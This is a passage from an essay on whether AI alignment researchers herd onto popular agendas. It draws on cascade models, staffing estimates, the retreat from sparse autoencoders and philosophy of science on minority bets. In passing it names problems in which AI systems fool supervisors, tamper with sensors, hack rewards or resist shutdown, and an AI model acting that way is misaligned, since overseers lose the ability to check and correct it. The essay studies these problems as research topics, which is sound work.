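0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

Now suppose both have joined, and the third person's own evidence is unfavourable. The probability of this is 0.595 × 0.3 ≈ 0.18 if the agenda is good and 0.195 × 0.7 ≈ 0.14 if it is bad. The agenda is therefore still about 57% likely to be good, so she joins despite her own evidence. She would also have joined if her evidence had been favourable, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice, faces the same decision and joins too, as does everyone after that.

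If the first two people choose differently, which happens 21% of the time, their evidence cancels out and the third person starts afresh. About 96% of lines have settled by the time four people have chosen. About 75% of lines settle on the right answer (0.595/0.79) and 25% on the wrong one, which is only slightly better than a single person acting alone, who would be wrong 30% of the time. If 11 people had shared their evidence and followed the majority, they would have been wrong only about 8% of the time.

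In this example, the choices of 50 people working on an agenda contain no more evidence than the two choices that started the cascade, so an observer should be 75% confident in the agenda however many people have joined. If undecided people followed their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, the line would be wrong only about 16% of the time.

Bikhchandani and his co-authors emphasised that cascades are fragile because so little evidence supports them. Suppose someone publishes a test that is right 90% of the time, and the agenda fails it. The odds change from about three to one in the agenda's favour to about three to one against. Even a newcomer with favourable evidence of her own should now stay away, so the cascade reverses at once.

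The same reasoning applies to people deciding whether to leave. If each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, two early departures are enough to make the third person leave, even if her own results are encouraging. Everyone would then abandon a good agenda about a quarter of the time. Departures may also be more noticeable than decisions to stay, since teams often announce a change of direction but rarely announce that they are carrying on.

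Cascades happen when people can see one another's choices but not the reasons for them. Real researchers also read papers, argue and change their minds, so a team that publishes its evidence when it leaves an agenda makes a cascade less likely. MIRI published only its leaders' conclusion when it gave up its 2017 research directions, but Google DeepMind's team described its experiments on sparse autoencoders in detail, so others could judge whether the results applied to their own work.

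### Reputation, jobs and mentors

People may also copy others to protect their reputations. In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein proposed a model in which good managers tend to agree because they see the same truth, while poor managers see only noise. A manager can therefore look competent by doing what other managers do.

Suppose half of all researchers are good judges of agendas and always reach the same view, while the other half choose at random between two agendas. An employer sees two researchers' choices and assumes that both followed their own judgement. He should put the chance that each is a good judge at 60% if they agree and 33% if they disagree. A researcher who needs a job therefore has a reason to copy the one who chose before her, even though nobody yet knows which agenda works. Publishing more evidence may not stop this copying, because she can keep quiet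 about any evidence that would set her apart.

Newcomers also need a supervisor, a grant and something to show for their first few months, and popular agendas offer more of all three. *Sparse Coding*, a page on the website of Arb Research's Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists authors for 43 outputs from the year to November 2025. Neel Nanda is an author of 12 of them. Anyone who wanted to work with him on interpretability had a reason to study sparse autoencoders, whatever they privately thought of the method.

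Career advice can move many people at once on the basis of a single judgement. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* notes that the advice organisation 80,000 Hours had made AI governance its top recommended career, after four years of recommending technical safety research.

### Wentworth's charge against the field

In December 2024 John Wentworth, who works on a theory of how different minds come to share the same concepts, accused most alignment researchers of choosing problems they can make progress on over those that might decide whether humanity survives. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares them to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth had hoped that the field would settle on a productive shared approach, but by then he considered that hope "basically dead".

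His main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice and Bob are new researchers with a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when nobody can check its answer. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, produces small but tangible results, and carries on. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but hardly anyone can measure how much that progress helps.

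Selection of this kind could fill a field with easy problems without anyone copying anyone else. Suppose 50 newcomers choose a hard problem and 50 an easy one, and funders renew only those who have results after a year. If 10% of those on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one have results, 5 people will remain on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one. After another year at the same rates, one or none will remain on the hard problem and about 32 on the easy one. A kill criterion could have the same effect if funders ask for equally quick results from every agenda.

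Wentworth also describes how AI companies select among views on alignment. In his example, a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI first and needs a safety strategy meets two respected thinkers. One believes alignment is incompatible with racing, while the other's views can be stretched to allow it. The executive adopts the second thinker's views, and the version that spreads through the company is more favourable to racing than the original.

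But he thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because newcomers drift towards easier problems before anyone has judged their work. Carol, another of his examples, is studying how to get knowledge out of an AI system when she realises that the system could tamper with the sensors people use to check it. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to an easier version of the problem. She may tell herself that the easier version is a useful step, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, according to Wentworth, she just doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful. This is herding, since her confidence comes from other people's behaviour.

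He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist and having them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good.

Wentworth says that he assumes the charge is true and leaves the evidence to other posts. He also accepts that, under his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones. His own agenda is one of the small theoretical ones that would gain if people believed him, though he may have chosen it because he already held this view.

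His choice of debate as the easy problem is also questionable. Researchers working on debate found the obfuscated arguments problem, and solving it for even some arguments took more than four years. An outsider can't always tell from an agenda's early results whether its researchers have avoided the hard part or are still working toward it.

### What the staffing figures can tell us

If the field herds, its staff and papers should be concentrated in a few agendas and move between them quickly. The 2024 and 2025 reviews give rough estimates of full-time staff for many of the same agendas.

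| Agenda | Staff, 2024 | Staff, 2025 | Outputs listed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders and related methods | 10–50 | 50–100 | 44 |
| AI control (getting useful work safely from models that may be hostile) | 9 | 5–50 | 22 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation (supervising strong models with weaker ones) | 10–50 | 2–20 | 4 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI (requiring proof that an AI system's outputs meet a safety specification) | 10–50 | 10–100 | 5 |
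| Causal abstraction (checking whether a network carries out a given algorithm) | 1–10 | 10–30 | 3 |
| Brain-like AGI safety (learning from the brain's social instincts) | 1 | 1–5 | 6 |

Work on sparse autoencoders seems to have grown and work on weak-to-strong generalisation to have shrunk, but the two ranges overlap or touch in every row, so the estimates are compatible with no change. The estimate for iterative alignment went from more than 1,000 people to more than 500, which doesn't show that AI developers halved their teams.

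The reviewers also changed how they worked. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* (2025) explains that they now base their categories less on prominent people and more on the type of solution. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, while the field grew by about 20% a year. At that rate, an equally thorough search would have found about 360 links in 2025, so most of the increase from 2024 probably came from a more thorough search.

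The data also has errors. Someone from AE Studio, a company with an entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, commented on the review that the titles of the three outputs listed for the company appeared to be invented. The commenter suspected that a language model had made them up and did not know how many other entries had the same problem.

The apparent exit from weak-to-strong generalisation is hard to interpret. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had promoted the agenda. The agenda may have shrunk because it lost its sponsor, because others followed the team out, or because people concluded that it would not work. In 2025, the reviewers also listed at least one paper with "weak to strong generalization" in its title under a different heading, so part of the decline may come from how they classified papers.

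The 2025 figures are more useful for comparing agendas within that year. The review's website (2025) lists 202 papers under *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, 183 under *Evals* (tests of what models can and will do) and 65 under *Theory*. Papers can appear more than once. Sparse autoencoders have 44 papers, compared with 10 for agent foundations. Another 57 papers are listed under attacking current models to see how they fail, almost as many as under all nine theoretical agendas together.

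This is roughly what Wentworth would expect, since experiments on existing models produce results faster than theory does. But a theorist may need two years for one paper, so counting papers exaggerates the difference in effort. The reviewers also admit that they mostly find "legible work on legible problems", the kind that already fits into a paper. Their search therefore has a similar bias, and could overlook some of the work that Wentworth says is missing.

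The website also compares agendas with a list of hard alignment problems drawn up by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 29 agendas that might help with AI systems whose goals go wrong in unfamiliar situations, and 26 that might help with systems that can fool their human supervisors. Only six address the problem that an AI system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist being shut down or changed, and none addresses the worry that people could not understand a plan good enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

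These labels are the reviewers' best guesses at what each agenda would help with if it succeeded. The two most popular problems are hard and important on most accounts, including Wentworth's, which is evidence against the simplest form of his charge that people are avoiding the hard part. But Carol would also have said that she was working on a system that could fool its supervisors, so someone has to read the work itself to find out whether the charge is true.

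The figures also don't distinguish herding from learning. Fifty people could join an agenda after reading the same convincing paper or after seeing the first two join, and the count would be the same. Training programmes could get better evidence by asking applicants to rank agendas privately before they see which mentors are available. If the rankings differ widely but the applicants' eventual projects do not, something other than their own evidence is influencing them, perhaps herding or just which mentors were available.

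### Did researchers herd out of sparse autoencoders?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it was pulling back from sparse autoencoders. If other researchers then left because a respected team had left, their exit would have been a cascade, even if the team was right to suspect that the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders.

We can test this first by looking at what people knew before the announcement. In January 2025 researchers at Stanford published AxBench, a benchmark on which simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts and at steering a model's behaviour. That month Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned different latents, with only about 30% matching in one large case. Thomas Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders could get similar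 interpretability scores on a trained network and on one with random weights, which has learned nothing. Kantamneni and colleagues' study of 113 tasks followed in February, although Nanda was one of its authors.

Several groups had therefore independently found serious problems, using different methods. Someone who left the agenda in April could have had good reasons without relying on DeepMind's judgement. She could also have learned from the announcement without herding, because it contained new experiments that she could examine.

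It is not clear that people left at all. Arb Research's estimate of 50–100 staff covers the year to November 2025, eight months of which came after the announcement. In that year sparse autoencoders had more listed outputs than any other interpretability agenda, and Paulo and Belrose themselves later published further work on related methods. There is no sign of a collapse, but papers appear months after the work starts, and work on many of the 44 outputs probably began before March.

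If people had followed DeepMind's team, they would have moved towards what the team now calls pragmatic interpretability. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates 30–60 staff but lists only three outputs, one of which is the team's own statement of its new strategy. The count ends just as the team published that statement, so a later count would be a better test of whether others followed.

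Who left also matters, because DeepMind's experiment tested detection of a known concept and gave people who used autoencoders for discovery little reason to stop. Suppose ten groups had been working on each use. If eight detection groups and one discovery group left, they were probably responding to the evidence. If six of each left, many were probably responding to the announcement itself. Nobody has published such a count, but researchers were still using latents to compare collections of text in 2026. That fits the first pattern better, though a few surviving projects are weak evidence.

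People can stop working on an agenda after an announcement without having decided to follow the announcer. Nanda was an author of more than a quarter of the outputs with listed authors. When he turned to other work, some projects he might have supervised would never have started, even if nobody else had changed their mind. This would shrink the agenda as a cascade would, but the remedy would be more supervisors rather than more independent judgement.

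This evidence suggests that DeepMind left because of what it had learned, and it doesn't show that other groups left as a herd. The case for herding into the agenda is stronger, because in 2024 many groups reduced reconstruction error before anyone had shown that lower error was useful. Even then, each group could say that it was working on a promising method with a clear measure of success, and nobody recorded how many had private doubts.

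### Narrowing in science at large

Studies of other sciences cover far more papers. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers and found that citations become more concentrated as a field grows. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 43.7% to a little over 20%.

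Chu and Evans think that when too many papers appear, readers fall back on well-known ones, and it becomes hard for new ideas to get noticed. This resembles a cascade, because a citation shows that someone used a paper but gives little evidence of how carefully they compared it with others. But a field can share a few standard references and still pursue many different agendas.

Alignment is also much smaller than the fields that showed the strongest effect. If the review's 800 links were one year's papers, the annual number would reach 10,000 in about 14 years at 20% growth a year. But alignment researchers also read and publish in the wider field of AI, which is already very large.

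*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, measured the variety of topics in AI preprints and found that it had stopped growing in recent years, even as deep learning spread rapidly. Research involving companies was less varied than purely academic research and more influential. Companies concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods and on AI's effects on society.

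Much of this narrowing could be a sensible response to evidence, since deep learning worked extremely well. The narrowing is still relevant to alignment because many of the field's best-paid jobs, and all of its access to unreleased models, depend on a few companies. Those companies have good reasons to prefer safety methods that suit the systems they already build. Alignment research could therefore narrow to fit their needs even if researchers were not herding.

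### The case for concentrating

A small field may be right to concentrate on a few agendas. Arb Research estimates that at least five of the agendas in its review have ten or fewer people working on them. There may be nobody outside a group that small who understands the work well enough to check it. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, attracted enough people to build shared tools, compare designs and repeat one another's experiments. Their weaknesses became clear within about two years, partly because so many people were studying them.

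Concentrating researchers on one agenda at a time can also produce answers sooner. Suppose 30 researchers want to test three agendas, and each test takes 30 person-years. If ten people work on each agenda, all three results arrive after three years. If all 30 work on one agenda at a time, the results arrive after one, two and three years, or two years on average.

This advantage disappears if large groups work inefficiently. If 30 people are only twice as fast as ten, the three results arrive after 1.5, 3 and 4.5 years, which averages three years again. It also disappears if everyone stays with each agenda for a year after its result is known, because the results then arrive after one, three and five years.

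A field that concentrates its researchers therefore needs to move on promptly, and people leaving an agenda together can be a sign that the field is working well. But everyone is then relying on the same test. If that test has a 10% chance of rejecting a sound agenda, all 30 people have the same chance of abandoning it together, leaving nobody working on it to notice the mistake.

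## Whether a field should keep minority bets

If one mistaken test can make every researcher leave a sound agenda, a field could protect itself by paying a few of them to stay. The agenda would then be a minority bet, which a few people pursue although most of the field thinks it is unlikely to work. Such a bet will probably fail, so funders need a reason to pay for it when they could support something more promising. Philosophers of science have studied when a community does better if some members work on an idea that everyone, including them, considers weaker.

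### Dividing twenty researchers between two agendas

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) uses the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning materials released. Almost every chemist in Europe favoured the theory in 1774, but chemists had abandoned it by 1804. Kitcher imagined that one day in 1787 an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier shifted the odds from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston to 51–49 against it. If every chemist had responded perfectly to the evidence, they would all have changed sides as soon as they heard the result. Each would have been reasonable, but nobody would have been left working on a theory with a 49% chance of being right.

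Suppose a field has 20 researchers to divide between two agendas, at most one of which can succeed. If n people work on an agenda, its probability of success is 0.5(1 − 0.8ⁿ) for the first and 0.2(1 − 0.8ⁿ) for the second. The first is more likely to succeed with the same number of people, but each extra person adds less than the one before.

| On the first agenda | On the second | Chance that the field succeeds |
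|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 49% |
| 16 | 4 | 60% |
| 12 | 8 | 63% |
| 8 | 12 | 60% |

The twentieth person on the first agenda adds about 0.14 percentage points to the field's chance of success. If she moved to the second agenda, where she would be the only person, she would add four points. Moving more people continues to help until 12 are on the first agenda and eight are on the second.

Kitcher gives a general formula for this kind of case. If N people are available and the agendas succeed with probabilities p₁(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ) and p₂(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), the best number to put on the first is

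n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

In the example, k is about 0.22, which gives 12. Dividing the work makes more sense when the field is large or the agendas are similarly promising. A field of five people should put all of them on the first agenda.

Assuming that at most one agenda can work simplifies the algebra, but the conclusion holds without that assumption. If the two agendas could succeed independently, the best split would be 13 to 7, with about a 56% chance that at least one succeeds.

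### Who would volunteer

Someone in charge of the field could assign eight researchers to the weaker agenda, but in practice researchers choose for themselves. If each picks the agenda that is more likely to work, all 20 choose the first and the field's chance of success is 49%. Kitcher argues that Larry Laudan's distinction between accepting an idea and pursuing it doesn't remove the problem. A scientist who wants only to reach the truth herself should usually pursue the theory she thinks is most likely to be true. She has a reason to pursue the weaker one only because other people are already working on the stronger one.

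Kitcher found that ambition can partly replace a central planner in dividing researchers between agendas. Suppose there is a prize for success, and everyone on the successful agenda has an equal chance of winning it. With all 20 researchers on the first agenda, each has about a 2.5% chance of the prize. Someone who moves to the second agenda alone has a 4% chance, so she moves. Others follow until 16 are on the first agenda and four on the second, when nobody can gain by switching. The field's chance of success is then 60%, so the field gets most of the possible improvement over having everyone on the first agenda.

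They stop before reaching a 12-to-8 split because each person considers her own share of the credit rather than how much she adds to the field's chance of success. The sixteenth person on the first agenda has a 3% chance of winning the prize but adds only about 0.35 percentage points to that chance of success. She would add 1.6 points on the second agenda. Researchers who cared only that somebody succeeded would compare these additions and settle at 12 to 8. Many alignment researchers do care about this, but they would need to know roughly how many people work on each agenda, so even rough staffing estimates are worth publishing.

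In science, the first person to make a discovery usually gets the credit, and those close behind get little. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens explains this priority rule as a way of dividing resources among research programmes to benefit society as much as possible. A second discovery of the same thing is usually worth much less than the first, so it makes sense to discourage people from joining a race that others will probably win.

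The rule also has drawbacks. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Strevens's defence relies on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated, and that the rule systematically discourages people from checking them. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that the rule looks less fair given how news of discoveries spreads through a community. Both problems could be worse for a minority bet, which may have nobody outside the team to repeat its experiments and few people to spread its results.

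Kitcher's mechanism is probably weak in alignment for another reason. In his model, researchers compete for credit that arrives when an agenda succeeds, but alignment researchers need jobs and publications long before that. Even a researcher who expects great credit if her minority bet succeeds may be unable to wait for it without a funder's support.

### Sharing results less widely

A field that starts out divided can still converge too soon. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers who are deciding whether to study a new treatment. They put the chance that it is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two put it above 50%, so only they test it. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both tests count slightly against it. After everyone hears both results, the most optimistic researcher's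 estimate falls to 46%, so all four work on the old treatment. That work teaches them nothing about the new one, so they will never discover their mistake.

If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, she would have estimated about 56% and run another test. Sharing evidence made each researcher better informed, but it also ended the experiments that could have corrected the group.

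Zollman then simulated small groups facing this kind of choice. In some groups, everyone saw everyone else's results. In others, the researchers formed a circle, and each saw only their two neighbors' results. The circles settled on the better option more often, because a run of misleading results reached only a few people and the rest continued testing. They also took longer, because good results spread slowly too.

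*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) finds that a group can keep its work divided either by limiting how much information its members share or by starting with extreme beliefs. If it does both, the researchers stay divided indefinitely.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations under a wider range of conditions. Zollman had assumed that the old option worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new option worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The researchers could then easily tell the options apart, so keeping results from them only slowed them down.

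Less communication therefore helped only when the problem was hard, meaning there were few researchers, little data in each round and options that were almost equally good. Zollman accepts this limit in a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025). He reports that models and laboratory experiments have consistently found that a variety of approaches helps on difficult problems, but says that whether the variety justifies slower agreement depends on the problem.

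### Hard problems with a deadline

Alignment seems to meet two of the three conditions. Some agendas have ten or fewer researchers, and experiments on today's models give only weak evidence about whether an agenda will work on future ones. We don't know whether alignment meets the third. One agenda may be far better than another. If so, good evidence would quickly show the difference, but researchers may not have a test that can produce it.

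The deadline is a stronger argument against limiting communication. In one of Rosenstock and colleagues' comparisons, 100 researchers who shared everything found the better option 99.12% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds. When 100 researchers were arranged in a circle, they found it every time but took 1,977 rounds. If each round were a month of experiments, the group that shared everything would finish in less than two years and the circle in about 165. Even a field with a fairly distant deadline should accept a slightly higher risk of error to avoid that delay. The gap was smaller in smaller groups, but the circle was always slower.

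Rosenstock and colleagues suggest keeping communication open and having more people keep testing an option that looks unpromising. In Zollman's medical example, the field could pay the most optimistic researcher to run one more test. If that test were as reliable as the others, it would have a 60% chance of favouring the new treatment. If it did, her estimate would return to about 56%, and she would continue testing without further persuasion. Everyone else would see her result and could change their minds too.

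They also suggest requiring a certain amount of data before the field accepts or rejects a theory. Alignment researchers could apply this by not counting an agenda as failed after a single negative result, especially if nobody has tested it in another setting. But a standard that requires years of data would be useless if the deadline came first.

Open communication also helps when some participants have a stake in the outcome. Rosenstock and colleagues mention other simulations in which well-connected groups did better than poorly connected ones when biased agents tried to sway the community. AI companies have commercial reasons to prefer some safety methods over others, so researchers who saw only the results of one company and its partners could be easier to mislead.

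### Covering different assumptions

The field has to decide which agendas deserve any researchers at all, as well as how many to put on each. Krakovna argued in 2017 that alignment research should be a portfolio in which different teams make different assumptions about future AI. On this view, an agenda is worth keeping if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions, even if other agendas seem more likely to succeed.

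She listed several assumptions that the field was neglecting. For example, hardly anyone was studying the safety of a general AI system built from many separately trained parts, or of systems that learn by less common methods such as evolution strategies. She also saw gaps within popular subjects. Most work on reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, was abstract and would benefit from experiments, and most proposals for avoiding harmful side effects needed a clearer account of what a side effect is.

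Krakovna's list did not mention large language models, which have since become central to alignment research. A portfolio can deliberately cover only the possibilities people have thought of. Krakovna recognised this problem and told researchers to look out for "unknown unknowns". She was interested in the idea of funders rejecting poor proposals and choosing among the rest by lottery, which would sometimes fund work based on an assumption that no committee would have chosen.

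Dividing the 20 researchers in the example raises the chance of success from 49% to 63%, because each extra person on an agenda adds less than the previous one. The case for dividing them therefore doesn't depend on the comparison with finance, which critics of the portfolio argument call misleading. They say an investor spreads her money to reduce the variation in her returns, usually accepting a lower average return in exchange, while a field trying to prevent a catastrophe should want the highest chance of success.

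The critics have a better case if an agenda becomes useful only when many people work on it. A safety method might reduce the risk very little until it is fully developed, and a researcher working alone may make poor progress. Kitcher considered this possibility too. In his second version, early recruits add little, later ones add much more, and further recruits eventually stop helping. If m people are needed for an agenda to reach its full chance p, then n people (up to m) give it a chance of

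p(3(n/m)² − 2(n/m)³)

The table applies this to 20 researchers and two agendas whose full chances are again 50% and 20%.

| People needed for an agenda's full chance | All 20 on the first | 12 on the first, 8 on the second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 70% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% |
| 20 | 50% | 39% |

Even if two people agree about how promising each agenda is, one who thinks alignment needs a single enormous joint effort can reasonably oppose dividing the field, while one who thinks small teams are enough should support it. People's skills also matter, because a researcher who is much better at working on the weaker agenda may contribute more there, even if the stronger one could use her.

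Neither version gives a strong reason to close a very small agenda in a field with some very large ones. Moving five of the 500 or more people who work on iterative alignment to a neglected idea would cut that workforce by at most 1%, though the work could suffer more if the five were unusually good.

People can disagree sharply about the best agenda and still agree that somebody should pursue the others. The dispute over ambitious interpretability ended close to this position. In the comments on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the critic who thought full understanding was unattainable still wanted the field to keep most of the agendas that pursue it, because they seemed more likely than other work to apply to very different future systems. Another commenter was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches, as long as both kept publishing.

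### Money for unpopular agendas

Several funders have recently said they want unusual proposals. In February 2025 Coefficient Giving invited applications for about $40 million in grants across 21 areas of technical safety research. Many involved experiments on language models, but the list also included theoretical work on what neural networks tend to learn and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence.

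Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. It invited proposals from fields such as complexity theory and game theory as well as machine learning. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and selected 60 projects. Geoffrey Irving, one of the founders of the debate agenda, was the institute's chief scientist at the launch, which put him in a position to help that agenda.

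How a funder combines its advisers' opinions can matter as much as its budget. Suppose five advisers score two proposals out of 10. They all give the first a 7, but the second gets 10, 10, 5, 4 and 3, an average of 6.4. A funder that ranks by average score will choose the first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and others, uses a procedure that favours proposals at least one adviser is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. This should help minority bets, though it also means one adviser's bad judgement can waste more money.

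After its 2017 research directions failed, MIRI tried to make sure that any idea with even a little hope of working received funding, whether at MIRI or elsewhere. It would put most of its own effort only into an idea that showed much more promise. A funder with these two thresholds can keep supporting an agenda without believing that it will succeed.

Announcements like these show what funders are willing to consider, but not how much money reached unpopular agendas. A fund can invite theoretical proposals and still give most of its money to experiments, perhaps because theorists applied less often or had fewer results. Funders could make their support for unpopular agendas easier to judge by publishing how much they awarded to each agenda and how many applications they rejected. Even then, an agenda that depends on a single donor could lose all its money if that donor changed her mind.

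### Neural networks and other survivors

Supporters of minority bets often appeal to the history of neural networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of the simplest kinds of network, and interest declined. Interest returned in the 1980s, when researchers showed how to train networks with several layers, but by the early 2000s much of the machine-learning community preferred other methods. Geoffrey Hinton and a fairly small group kept working on neural networks, and in 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a programme that he led. In 2012 a network built by Hinton and two of his students won a major image-recognition competition with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Most of the field soon switched to neural networks.

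The story shows that a small group can preserve skills a field will later need. Hinton's team benefited from faster processors and a very large collection of labelled images, neither of which existed when neural networks first fell out of favour. If everyone had abandoned the method, researchers with these new tools might have taken longer to discover what it could do.

Neural networks had also produced useful results while they were unpopular. In the 1990s Yann LeCun and his colleagues built networks that banks used to read handwritten cheques. A funder in 2004 therefore had more evidence than Hinton's confidence. Supporters who compare their agenda with neural networks should be able to point to some comparable success, or explain why one isn't possible yet.

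The more serious weakness of the comparison, as with Newton and Darwin, is survivorship bias. People remember neural networks because they succeeded. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing an enormous number of facts and rules by hand. He worked on it until his death in 2023, and it did not lead to general AI. Lenat was as persistent as Hinton, so someone choosing between them in 1990 could not have used persistence to tell which would succeed.

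Suppose a field supports 100 minority bets, each with a 3% chance of success. About three will succeed, and later generations will read about those three. If each bet employs four people for ten years, the field uses 4,000 person-years, or about 1,300 per success. That would be worthwhile for a method as important as neural networks, but not for a small improvement. We can use history to justify supporting such bets only if we count the failures too.

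Kitcher's own examples raise a similar problem. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists continued to develop the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks this was good for geology. He also thinks it was good that Joseph Priestley and a few others kept trying to make the phlogiston theory work, although it was wrong. So a decision to keep a minority bet can be right even when the bet loses, but it has to be justified by what people knew at the time.

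### The amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's research shows the risk of giving minority ideas too little support. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that the disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid builds up in the brain. This became the leading hypothesis, and drug companies tested one treatment after another without success. In 2019 the health news site STAT reported complaints from more than two dozen scientists that supporters of the amyloid hypothesis had made it hard to publish or get funding for other ideas.

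The leading hypothesis then had a partial success. In a trial of about 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's, published in 2022, an antibody called lecanemab removed amyloid and slowed decline by 27% over 18 months. The difference from placebo was less than half a point on an 18-point scale, and some patients had swelling or bleeding in the brain. The result supports the view that amyloid contributes to the disease, but the drug does not stop it or restore what patients have lost.

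Judging the hypothesis only by its failed trials would have ended this work too early. But its partial success doesn't show that the field was right to concentrate so heavily on it. That depends on what other approaches would have achieved with some of the same money, and they might also have failed. In 2025 a small trial of an antiviral drug, based on the idea that herpes infections contribute to Alzheimer's, found no benefit. If researchers had been able to test that idea properly twenty years earlier, they could have moved on to others sooner, or found a better way to pursue it.

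The example suggests judging the majority's alignment agenda separately from the minority's share of the funding. A popular agenda may deserve more funding than any rival and still receive too much of the total.

### What a minority bet owes in return

A field can't fund every unpopular idea, so it should favor minority bets whose assumptions could be true even if those of the main agendas are false. Suppose the main agenda has a 50% chance of working. A small agenda with a 10% chance adds nothing to the field's chance of success if it would work only when the main one does. Another with only a 3% chance, but which would work only if the main one failed, raises the field's chance from 50% to 53%. Supporters of a minority bet should be able to describe a plausible situation in which everyone else's methods fail and theirs work.

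The researchers also owe the field an honest record, as Lakatos demanded, including failed experiments and what most people think of the agenda's chances of success. They receive support partly so that others can learn from them. If some results are too dangerous to publish, the researchers should at least show them to a trusted outside reviewer.

A minority bet needs enough people to have a real chance. Suppose that, in Kitcher's second version, an agenda needs five people to reach its full 20% chance, while all 20 researchers are working on another agenda with a 50% chance. Someone who moves alone has about a 2.1% chance of winning the prize, compared with 2.5% if she stays, so she won't move. If two people move together, each has a 3.5% chance, and others then have a reason to join them. Kitcher suggested that the head of a laboratory could solve this problem by moving a whole group at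 once. A funder could do the same by paying for a small team instead of giving individual grants to people who may never work together.

How many people a minority bet needs depends on the work. Two theorists may be enough to develop a proof and check each other's mistakes, while a team that trains its own models may need engineers and a large computing budget. If the funder can't afford the minimum, an understaffed team may be worse than no team, and shelving the agenda would then be cheaper.

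A minority bet also needs stopping conditions. These should concern what makes the bet worth keeping, not whether the majority still disagrees, since most of the field already thinks it will fail. Work might end if an experiment refutes the bet's distinct assumption, another team covers the same assumption with a better method, or too little time remains to use even a successful result. If the agenda becomes popular, it should lose its special protection and compete for money like any other.

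A funder might apply these requirements to agent foundations. Its supporters insist on a formal theory, which sets it apart from the main agendas. A few theorists working together can make progress on it, and they publish much of their work. Its supporters would still need to say which results they expect within the next few years and what they would conclude if those results did not arrive. A funder could support them on those terms and review the decision at the end of that period.
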